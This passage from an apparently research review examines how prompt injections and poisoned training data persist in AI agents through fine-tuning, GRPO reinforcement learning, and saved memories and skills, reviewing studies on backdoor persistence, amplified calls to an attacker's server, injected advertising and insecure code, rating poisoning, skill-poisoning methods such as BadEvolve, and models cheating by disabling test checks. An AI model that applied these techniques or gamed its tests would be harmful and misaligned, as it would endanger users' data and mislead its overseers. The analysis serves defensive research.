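Inoculation also has drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that it made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked, and that small changes in wording could ruin its effect. Applying it to clean data caused no significant loss of performance, though one model became worse at following instructions.

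When Khalifa and colleagues used inoculation during reinforcement learning, cheating almost disappeared once they dropped the instruction, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better. The model then hardly cheated at any point in later training and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

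Recontextualization extends inoculation to reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts under one prompt, and the developer trains it on them as if they came from another. To suppress a behaviour, the developer should use a training prompt that allows it more openly than the generation prompt did. The reward-hacking case study did the reverse, using a prompt that encouraged hacking for generation and a neutral one for training. Tan and colleagues describe recontextualization as effective against specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. Their evidence doesn't involve injections or tool outputs written by outsiders.

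### What remains after inoculation

A model trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behaviour when it sees the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model gave Hitler's 31% of the time. With inoculation, it almost never did so in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. In some runs, a prompt with the opposite meaning also brought the behaviour back.

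The students in *Malice in Agentland* behaved similarly when the original injection was present. If the injected text in the training record did limit the side action to cases where that text appears, it also taught the student a trigger that the attacker knows. Keeping the text therefore risks a backdoor, while deleting only the text risks teaching the student to take the action unprompted. Deleting the action, or the whole run, avoids both risks.

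Prompts that only resemble the trigger may also set off the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token instead of an ordinary sentence, to try to limit the behaviour to prompts containing the token. Prompts that hinted at the training context still increased misbehaviour, and English synonyms for the token often did too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats an inoculation phrase that is put back into the prompt as a learned trigger, and tests further training that teaches the model to answer as it would without the phrase.

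The result might also depend on whether the teacher and the student are the same model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt, the model gave harmful answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if a different model had written the false answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Training on its own answers also eliminated the harmful answers under prompts that only resembled the original. The benefit appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. Training a model on its own runs in which it obeyed injections might therefore produce a narrower trigger than training it on a stronger teacher's runs, but only for some models.

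### When a filter removes the action too

Deleting every run with a visible side action may not make the training data safe, because a student can pick up a trait from data that doesn't display it, an effect called "subliminal learning". In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks. They threw out every plan that mentioned deletion and trained a student on the rest.

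The researchers gave the student tasks in which it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action, such as archiving a file. In the most realistic version, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect:

| Eight-billion-parameter Llama model | Destructive action came first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random tasks | 5.1% | 5.4% |
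| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control students show that not all training on short plans has this effect. The results varied widely, though. In a simpler test without execution, three students trained the same way chose destruction first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. A language model that checked the filtered plans found only one bad plan in 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the effect.

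Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what transmitted the trait. The filter may have contributed, because it discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans in the three runs. This left the student with a skewed selection of tasks, even though every remaining plan looked harmless. But the trait also passed to larger students when the filter kept most of the data, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

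The experiment differs from environment poisoning because training had changed the deleting teacher's weights, so its preference could affect everything it wrote. A teacher that obeys an injection usually has no such preference and acts because of text on the page. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared, and its students inherited nothing measurable. This suggests that discarding whole runs could work well against an ordinary teacher that has met an injection, although the researchers warn that they may not have trained the trigger strongly enough.

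Self-training could be riskier. If the first round teaches the student to leak data, the next teacher is a model whose weights have already changed. Removing its visible leaks from the training data might then be less effective than removing the original teacher's. But Dang and colleagues studied deletion and file permissions, and note that data theft might not pass from teacher to student in the same way.

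## Does rewarding outcomes remove the behaviour, leave it alone or strengthen it?

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the end result. The shopping agent would earn 1 if the right lamp were on its way to the right address and 0 otherwise, so the reward, like the success filter, can miss a side action.

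Unlike training on a teacher's successful runs, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and penalises everything it did in a failed run. An injected habit could therefore fade if it makes runs fail, or become more common if it makes them succeed.

### How GRPO scores a run

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If *r* is the reward and *G* the number of attempts, run *i* gets the advantage

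$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in a run gets the same advantage. According to *TACO* (2026), GRPO therefore reinforces a tool call whenever the run ends correctly, even if the call contributed nothing, and penalises good early reasoning if a later call makes the answer wrong.

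Suppose the agent attempts the lamp task eight times and succeeds four times. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Adding up the advantages of the runs that contain the side action gives the net push on it:

| Runs with the side action | Net push under GRPO | Share of the runs a success filter would keep |
|---|---|---|
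| 2 successes, 2 failures | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 successes, 1 failure | +2 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 success, 3 failures | −2 | 1 of 4 |
| All 8 runs | 0 | 4 of 4 |

If the side action appears in two successes and two failures, the updates for and against it cancel, but if it appears in three successes and one failure, training reinforces it, even if it didn't affect the results. If the agent takes the side action in all eight attempts, GRPO has no run without it to compare against, so the habit can survive even if it causes some of the failures.

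For a side action that appears in *k* runs of a group, the net push is

$$\sum_{i \text{ with side action}} A_i = \frac{k\,(p_S - p)}{\sigma}$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub> is the success rate of those *k* runs, *p* the success rate of the whole group and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The push is positive when the selection ratio within the group is above 1. Because the comparison is between attempts at the same task, a side action no longer gains from turning up mainly on easy tasks, as it can under an ordinary success filter.

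Training on successes alone has no negative term. In the third row, the side action appeared in one success and three failures. A success filter discards the failures and leaves four examples, one of which contains the action. Training on these examples makes the action more likely in a student that has never taken it. GRPO would have made the action less likely. The contrast is weaker when a model trains on its own successes, because the three successes without the action lower its share from a half towards a quarter.

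GRPO also reinforces rare successes most strongly. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1 when four succeed. A side action that lets the agent complete a task it would normally fail can therefore spread quickly. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A reward unrelated to a behaviour pushes it neither up nor down on average, but the model can still change. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, gave a four-billion-parameter model random rewards on counting problems, and its accuracy dropped from 67.3% to 47.7%, though this was a single training run. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, which is called clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that clipping allows choices that are already likely to gain more probability than unlikely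 ones, which might strengthen an existing habit even when the reward doesn't favour it. Studies of random rewards disagree about how much this matters.

### Why developers use both methods

Fine-tuning on successes remains a serious alternative to GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it performed nearly as well on reasoning problems, and that GRPO's main advantage came from discarding problems on which every attempt failed. In Chaudhry's comparison, which used the same problems and checking program for both methods, GRPO beat fine-tuning on successes by 8 to 11 points, even though Chaudhry tuned the settings only for fine-tuning.

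In that experiment, GRPO mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98% of a sample of 100 problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. But the chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 42.5% to 70–77%. Depending on the training set, 56–85% of the improvement on the main test came from the hardest third of the problems.

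*Echo Chamber* (2025) studied small models trained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning amplified one style of answer from the mixture and nearly eliminated the others. A side action that a fine-tuned agent takes once in 500 runs could become more common in the same way if it raises the reward.

### When the trigger is missing from training

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning removes an existing backdoor. They took the seven-billion-parameter shop agent from their direct-poisoning experiment, which had trained on data in which 5% of runs were poisoned, and trained it further with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

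Over three passes through the tasks, the agent's task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, with nearly all of the gain in the first pass. The attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward gives no negative signal against a backdoor when the poisoned runs can still complete their tasks. That is probably true, but their experiment didn't test it, because the trigger never appeared during the reinforcement learning. If the agent leaks only when it sees the trigger, none of its training runs contained a leak for GRPO to reward or punish, and even a reward that subtracted points for every leak would have left the backdoor in place. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor can persist through training that never activates it, but not what would happen if the agent kept meeting the injection while it trained.

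*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found a similar result with a backdoor planted much earlier in training. A four-billion-parameter command-line agent went through fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then GRPO on command-line tasks, all with clean data. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. When the trigger was ordinary-looking file paths, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after GRPO. When it was a rare string of symbols, the rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. With similar results from two different pipelines, the claim that backdoors persist through clean reinforcement learning is fairly well supported, at least for small models.

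### When the side action earns a reward

In the next experiment, the side action helped the agent succeed. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to forward users' questions to an outside server that returned correct answers. An attacker who ran such a server would see every question, and the model would score better for using it.

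The researchers fine-tuned two models, the open Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on ordinary question-and-answer data plus some poisoned examples. In the poisoned examples, the assistant sends the question to the server and builds its answer from the reply. The researchers chose versions that did this in at most 0.2% of cases after fine-tuning. They then trained these versions with GRPO on clean questions about science, mathematics, medicine and databases, using an unmodified reward for correct answers. At this stage the attacker controlled only the server, which looked up the answers in public datasets.

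By the end of training, the models called the server on 40% to 98% of the training questions. They also called it on 13% to 30% of questions from two datasets that neither stage of training had used. In the main run with Haiku, calls began to increase after about 40 training steps and reached roughly 98%. Calls also increased in three repeats with different random seeds, but ended between 40% and 65%.

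One Qwen run shows why the calls spread. As the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97%. If the model's own answers were right about 44% of the time and the server's about 97%, the selection ratio was about 2.2, close to the maximum for a model that starts at 44%. Lai and colleagues also measured the advantages directly, and found that runs with a server call scored higher than the others in their groups before the calls became common. Although they report no calls in the first 144 steps of one run, they also report that calls had an advantage at about step 80 of that run, so calls were probably very rare in those steps rather than absent.

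The attack also worked with a trigger. When the poisoned examples contained a call to the server only if a certain instruction appeared in the question, GRPO raised Qwen's call rate on new questions with that instruction from about 1% to about 30%, while the rate without it stayed at zero. Haiku's call rate reached about 73% with the trigger, but was also about 7% without it.

The attack needs an unusual amount of access. An attacker has to poison an earlier stage of training, the training environment has to allow outgoing connections, and the server has to stay online and have the answers. Lai and colleagues got the answers from public datasets, which wouldn't contain them if the developer wrote its own private tasks. For a very capable model, the attacker might also struggle to find a better source of answers than the model itself.

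### How strong the seed has to be

Reinforcement learning can reward a call only if the model makes it. Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step GRPO run with a Qwen model fine-tuned on fewer poisoned examples (2% of the total), and the calls never spread.

The published settings for Qwen suggest why there might be a minimum starting rate. Each training step used 16 questions with four attempts each, or 64 runs. A model that initially called the server in 0.2% of runs would do so about once every eight steps. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would do so about once every 1,600 steps, and training would probably end before the first call.

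It is unclear how many poisoned examples are needed to reach this minimum, because the paper's figures conflict. According to the appendix, poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. But the failed run used 2%, which Lai and colleagues describe as lower than the rate that worked. The appendix also gives about 3,000 as the number needed for the version without a trigger. The fine-tuning data came in equal parts from three datasets, and the smallest, GSM8K, has fewer than 9,000 problems. If no examples were repeated, the total would be at most about 26,000, and 3,000 would be more than 10% of it.

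Other experiments in the paper list 500 or 100 poisoned examples for the version without a trigger. With a trigger, the appendix reports success with 9 examples for Haiku and 30 for Qwen, but later gives Qwen's threshold as 40 to 45. The growth appears in both models and across repeats, so it doesn't depend on these figures, but a developer can't use them to determine how small a poisoned share is safe.

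The result also changes how to read the thresholds in *Malice in Agentland*. Forty poisoned shop runs gave the student model an attack success rate of 0%, which looked harmless, but a behaviour that hardly ever appears in tests can still become more common during reinforcement learning if it raises the reward. Calling a server that returns useful answers would raise the reward, while leaking an address wouldn't.

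### Training on text from a tool

Lai and colleagues then tested a prompt injection during reinforcement learning by having the server add to its correct answers an instruction to copy a product recommendation into the agent's reply. Copying the recommendation earned no reward itself, but it occurred in rewarded runs because the same server call had supplied the right answer. GRPO therefore gave the copying the same advantage as the useful action in the same run.

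The researchers asked Qwen3-8B 103 new questions about which 3D printer to buy. Over 380 steps, mentions of the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the brand the model originally preferred fell from 64% to 21%.

In a second version, the server attached examples of insecure code. The researchers tested the models on 300 new programming questions and counted only the answers in which the model hadn't called the server:

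| Poisoned fine-tuning examples (Qwen3-8B) | Insecure answers before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

The first row shows that reinforcement learning alone is not the cause. A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model changed much less, for example from 12% to 22% with 50 poisoned examples.

In these tests the model wrote insecure code without any injected text in its context. Loss masking means a model isn't trained to produce tool outputs, but if it copies an attacker's text into its own reply, training treats that text as the model's action and reinforces it. An agent may therefore be more likely to keep repeating an attacker's text once the injection is gone than to keep sending something elsewhere, although no one has compared the two directly.

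Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so the bias never formed. In one reply, it described the message as an apparent attempt to make it advertise a product. It still sent users' questions to the server, because nothing in that exchange looked suspicious enough to refuse. The refusal stopped the process at its first step, the agent's compliance, but only for the kind of request that the model's safety training had covered.

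Of these experiments, this one comes closest to environment poisoning under reinforcement learning, because an agent obeyed text in a tool's output and its weights changed as a result. But it began with poisoned fine-tuning data, which had taught the agent to contact the server.

### When the teacher cheats on its own

In *Countdown-Code*, o4-mini sometimes cheated by editing the test program instead of solving the puzzle, though no attacker had planted these runs. Khalifa and colleagues asked whether the few cheating runs that passed the filter were enough to change how student models behaved under reinforcement learning.

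The researchers first ran GRPO on eight models without any fine-tuning. The test program, which the models could edit, determined the reward, apart from a small amount for correct formatting. Only two of the eight learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on o4-mini's passing runs and ran GRPO again. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, so the same contaminated data can affect models very differently.

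Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned a particular way of cheating from the fine-tuning data. It almost always cheated by disabling the check in the test program. A three-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number instead.

As cheating spread, some models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where models cheated in a different way, by writing the expected test results into their programs. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, a judge model labelled 3% as cheating before any training and 38% after both stages. These figures are approximate because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

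Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on datasets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. With more cheating in the data, the models started cheating earlier, and two of the three reached a higher final rate. The researchers conclude that the share of bad examples matters, and they contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number is enough. But every dataset was the same size, so the number of cheating examples rose with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, and the results don't show which of the two made the difference.

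Removing the cheating runs before fine-tuning left the student with no examples of the loophole being used. This prevented almost all of the cheating, even with the same flawed reward.

That result is encouraging for developers who can find the bad runs. Khalifa and colleagues could find all of them because a computer can check whether an arithmetic expression reaches its target. Developers have no equally exact way to check whether a customer wanted her address sent to an outside server.

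### When users choose the winners

Some developers also train on users' ratings, where the selection rule is whether somebody pressed the thumbs-up button. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that an ordinary user can exploit this selection rule without access to the training data.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a normal answer and a false or harmful one, then gives a good rating whenever the model picks the false or harmful one. The random choice makes the attack efficient because that answer appears often enough to be rated, but not so often that training has little left to change. The developer later trains on these ratings together with everyone else's.

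Hillel and colleagues simulated this with a seven-billion-parameter model and 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. One goal was to make the model believe in an invented animal. On multiple-choice questions without the attacker's instructions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% after. The figure after training was 65% when the attacker had also added the target question to each prompt. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

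The attack was less reliable when the model had to write its own answer. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions, but at the same level of poisoning it hardly ever mentioned the invented animal or the false news. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it something new, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing behaviour.

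The number of poisoned ratings again seemed to matter more than their share. For the financial news, 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the rate was still 73% when the poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. This training method used single good or bad ratings. With a method that compares pairs of answers, the false claim gained only 11 percentage points in multiple-choice questions. The second method therefore seems to have been much harder to poison, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

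In this attack, the person who gives the instruction also rates the answer, so nobody else has to approve the bad answer. An injection on a web page would depend on the ratings of honest customers. The woman who ordered the lamp sees only that it arrived, and may well rate the session highly without knowing that the agent also sent her address to a stranger. Her rating would then act as a success filter that checks even less than the shop's database does.

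Small incentives can also shape commercial models without an attacker. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit was harmless and didn't show up as a sudden drop in test scores, so it grew over several model generations before OpenAI traced it. Lai and colleagues cite this as a case of a reward signal strengthening a habit that nobody noticed at first.

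### What rewards strengthen, ignore and suppress

Whether an outcome reward changes a side action depends on whether the action occurs during training and whether it changes the agent's chance of success.

| During reinforcement learning, the side action | Example | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Occurs and raises the success rate | Calling a server with correct answers; disabling a test; obeying a page that withholds its content from agents that refuse | Strengthened |
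| Occurs and makes no difference | Sending an address while completing the order | No consistent push |
| Occurs and lowers the success rate | Leaving for an attacker's website; issuing a refund that the check detects | Suppressed |
| Never occurs, because its cue is missing | The shop backdoor under clean GRPO | Left alone |

The experiments with the server and the puzzles support the first row, and the two persistence tests support the last. The middle rows follow from the arithmetic of GRPO. Lai and colleagues draw the same conclusion but didn't test it.

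The success rates from *DoomArena*'s shop tasks give a rough idea of how weakly training might push an agent towards or away from leaking data. In a group of eight attempts, four of which leak data, those rates would give the leak an average net push of about +0.2 for GPT-4o and −0.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and neither differs reliably from zero. Calls to the server in Lai and colleagues' experiment would get a net push of about +2.3.

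An agent that had learned to leak addresses would therefore probably still leak them after reinforcement learning, even if the injection appeared throughout training. Boisvert and colleagues, by contrast, trained an agent to leave for another website. That agent probably failed its task almost every time it left, so GRPO should teach it to stay, but only if the trigger appears in the training tasks and the agent sometimes ignores it. Training only on clean pages would leave this backdoor in place too.

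## Can injections last through saved memories and skills, without any training?

An agent can carry a habit from one session to the next without any change to its weights, by saving text and reading it later. Many agents now do this automatically, and in 2026 several research groups published attacks on these agents. The attacks needed far fewer bad examples than fine-tuning does, though some experiments checked only what the agent saved, not what it did afterwards.

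### How agents save what they learn

A memory is a note, fact or log saved from an earlier session. The software looks it up when a new task seems related. A skill is a set of instructions for a kind of task, such as editing spreadsheets. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a common format, used in Claude Code and other products, in which a skill is a folder containing a text file and sometimes scripts. The agent sees a short description of each skill when it starts and opens the full instructions when it needs them. In March 2026, people still wrote most skills by hand.

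*Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, was an early system that wrote its own skills. It chooses a goal, writes a program to reach it and checks the result. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that a critic sends failed programs back for another attempt, and that successful ones go into a library. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that Voyager discovered 73% fewer items without the critic. The library also helped a different agent solve tasks it couldn't solve without it, so a library can remain useful after the agent that built it is gone.

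Newer systems learn from records of office work. *SkillClaw* (2026) collects sessions from many users, and a model decides whether to refine a skill, create one or do nothing. Every user then receives the update, with no human approval required. *Trace2Skill* (2026) extracts lessons from individual runs and merges them into one skill. SkillOpt edits a skill and keeps the edit only if the agent's score on a separate set of tasks doesn't fall. Such checks matter even without an attacker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 percentage points on average.

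Saving a lesson also gives it more authority. In the lamp example, the planted instruction came from a web page, which a model can learn to distrust. If the software turns that run into a shopping skill that includes sending the address away, the next agent reads this step as part of its own procedures.

### What passes a check on success

In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a harmful step could enter a SkillClaw skill. In each batch of 30 sessions on spreadsheet tasks, the researchers rewrote three successful sessions so that a harmful step seemed to have helped the agent succeed. After one update, the step appeared in the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%).

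The attack succeeded much more often when it appeared in several sessions. In a smaller test, one bad session among 30 was enough in 5 of 25 trials, two were enough in 21 trials, and three were enough in all 25. Three bad sessions among 100 were still enough in 22 of 25 trials. A system that looks for reusable lessons should ignore a one-off event, but a few consistent bad sessions look like the kind of pattern it is meant to learn.

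Chen and colleagues got the 91% figure with two of SkillClaw's optional checks switched off, one on the quality of sessions and one on new skills before release. They also wrote the bad records themselves, so the trials don't show how often an injection would produce such records. They examined only the text of the skill after a single update. No agent carried out the harmful step, and they didn't test how long it would last. An agent with a poisoned skill solved 20% of ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18% for an agent with no skill, but they don't report a score for a clean skill.

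Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, tested an attacker with less control. In their Trajectory Backdoor Attack, the attacker only submits tasks, and the system's own agent produces the records. Half of the 40 runs in a batch contained a trigger and a small extra action, such as writing a code into a spreadsheet. The researchers then tested the updated skill on new tasks that contained the trigger but no instruction to take the action.

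An attack counted as successful only if the agent also completed the task correctly. With a Qwen model, attacks succeeded in 45.6% of triggered tasks on SkillOpt and 51.1% on Trace2Skill. With GPT-5.5, they succeeded in about 70% on both. In most of the remaining cases, the agent failed the task. On SkillOpt, the Qwen agent completed 50.0% of the triggered tasks, and about nine in ten of those included the extra action. SkillOpt's score check offered little protection, as expected when the selection ratio is close to 1.

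*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BadEvolve, a method in which a model revises the poisoned tasks over five rounds. After each round, the model identifies whether the attack failed because the rule never entered the skill, the agent didn't open the skill, or the agent opened it and ignored the rule. Across four systems and three benchmarks, the agent took the extra action in 79.6% of triggered tasks, compared with 37.6% for Luo and colleagues' method. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 points on average, and adding the trigger lowered it by at most another 3.3 points. However, nearly a third of the tasks the systems learned from were poisoned, and the researchers didn't test whether the rule survived later updates.

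SkillOpt sometimes resisted this attack. It ranks proposed edits, and it often dropped the attacker's rule because the rule didn't affect whether answers were correct. At first, the rule entered the skill in two of five runs. After the attacking model reworded the tasks, the rule entered in four of five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. Checking whether each lesson improves results is stricter than checking whether the run succeeded, but SkillOpt's ranking depended partly on how the rule was worded.

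Lin and colleagues also tested an attack meant to make the agent give wrong answers. The attacker supplied the reference answers for the poisoned tasks, so the system's success check counted wrong answers as correct and offered no protection. In the strongest result, the trigger made the agent get 80.0% of the answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

### Lessons from failed runs

A success filter discards failed runs, but Trace2Skill also learns from failures. Chen and colleagues mixed altered records of three failed runs with records of 27 ordinary failures. The altered records made it look as if the agent had failed because it hadn't taken the harmful step. Trace2Skill wrote the step into a skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). In this experiment, too, the researchers stopped after one update and examined only the text of the skill.

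How often a harmful step got through depended on what the system was looking for:

| Harmful step | SkillClaw, from successful runs | Trace2Skill, from failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data away | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Deleting source files | 92.7% | 82.7% |
| Changing the source of software packages | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Disabling safety checks | 97.3% | 18.7% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a missing setup step can plausibly explain a failed spreadsheet task, but an active safety check rarely can. Developers therefore can't assume that a step one system rejects will also fail in another.

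### One injection, many later sessions

In the attacks so far, the attacker supplied tasks or records. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) instead added one malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions and supports five memory systems. The software saves a record after every session, whether or not the agent completed its task, so records don't have to pass a success filter.

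These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. The "optimised" column uses instructions that another model had improved for each memory system.

| Memory system | Instruction stored, at least in part | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed in later tasks | Obeyed, optimised | Obeyed when memory already held about 50 harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
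| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

When the agent first read the ordinary version of the instruction, it obeyed in only 21–25% of runs, but the instruction still entered memory in most of the other runs. A teacher that ignores an injection produces a harmless example for fine-tuning, whereas an ignored instruction in memory can come back in later sessions, when the agent may obey it.

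The last column probably better reflects an assistant that someone has used for months. Part of the drop comes from the tasks in that test, which covered four kinds of work. But every system also obeyed less often than on the same mixed tasks without the earlier sessions, because harmless memories competed with the planted one. Even so, agents using Memora obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences.

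The effect usually faded. In the mixed tasks without earlier sessions, agents using four of the memory systems followed the planted instruction less often as time passed, but the agent using Letta still followed it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Letta always keeps some text in the agent's context, and the planted instruction could end up there. Agents completed 66–80% of their tasks after the ordinary injection. With the optimised version, the agent using Letta completed 54%, down from 69%, so the attack sometimes had side effects.

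In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) attacked Claude Code and OpenClaw running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. A user gave the agent a document containing a quiz question and a planted request to remember a harmful rule. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%, and both answered at least 80% of the questions correctly with every model. In later sessions, Claude Code leaked data in 81.7% of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5%. If the harmful rule was already saved at the start of all these later trials, as the figures suggest, a planted document would lead to a later leak about 55% of the time in Claude Code and 41% in OpenClaw.

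Five harmless sessions in between lowered the leak rates by different amounts. Claude Code's rate fell only from 97% to 93% for calendar tasks, but from 87% to 50% for forms. OpenClaw's rate for emails fell from 37% to 10%.

### Why a summary looks safer than the run

A summary is meant to keep the steps that future agents can reuse and omit the details of one session. In the lamp case, it might keep the step that sends the address to a server but omit the web page where the instruction appeared. A reviewer would then see the step but no sign that a stranger had suggested it. Summaries can also omit the conditions under which a lesson applies. *SkillPoison* (2026) studies successful experiences that are valid where they occurred but become harmful when a skill applies them more widely.

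Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, measured how much harder harmful content was to detect after records were turned into skills. They gave two systems that do this, SkillX and Anything2Skill, 65 harmful records in which the bad action looked like a normal part of the work. A model acting as judge flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills SkillX made from them.

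That comparison probably overstates the effect. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 records, or about four per record. If only one skill per record contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would flag just 25% of the skills. Anything2Skill gives a fairer comparison because it made only 30 skills from 27 records, and detection still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

A skill's name and description can make the judge less likely to flag it. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. A reviewer might therefore do better to read a skill's steps before its description.

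The experiment provides less evidence about what agents would do with these skills. Ying and colleagues report that the software selected a harmful skill in 56.2% of attack tasks on SkillX, but 305 of the 356 skills in that library came from harmful records. They counted a selection as harmful if automatic detectors flagged the skill, and they didn't measure whether agents completed their tasks. They also don't describe checking that the original runs had succeeded.

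### Deleting the source

Deleting the bad record doesn't remove the skill made from it. Ying and colleagues tested the same 25 tasks under three conditions. The attack triggered in 17 tasks when the agent could read the original record, in 10 when it used the skills, and in 8 when it used the skills after the researchers deleted the records.

Copies cause a similar problem. An agent that obeys a saved instruction may save the new session too, creating a second entry with the same content. In MemoryDojo, 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of an optimised instruction included a copy from a later session, and 13% included only such copies. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes coding agents that rewrite a planted pattern into their own skills, which can remain after someone removes the planted skills.

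Later learning doesn't necessarily remove the bad rule either. Luo and colleagues updated poisoned SkillOpt skills up to five more times using only clean runs, and the attack success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%.

### Defences the researchers tried

Chen and colleagues report the most promising result, from a small pilot. Their check accepted a new lesson only if it had support from at least three users and three distinct groups of sessions, with no single source supplying most of the evidence. It blocked all 25 poisoned updates and accepted the one clean example they tried. One clean example is too few to estimate how often the check would reject useful lessons, and an attacker with many accounts might get around it.

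Models trained as safeguards gave inconsistent protection. In Luo and colleagues' tests, switching to the safeguard version lowered the attack success rate from 53.9% to 43.3% for a 20-billion-parameter model but raised it from 47.8% to 51.7% for a 120-billion-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues placed a reminder before and after each request, telling the agent not to save rules from outside sources without the user's consent. In calendar tasks, this cut the share of planted rules saved from images and PDFs to between 0% and 7%. When the rules were in plain text, Claude Code still saved 84% of them and OpenClaw saved 67%. Another reminder told the agents to ask before disclosing information because of a saved rule, but agents with poisoned memory still leaked data in 96.7% of trials.

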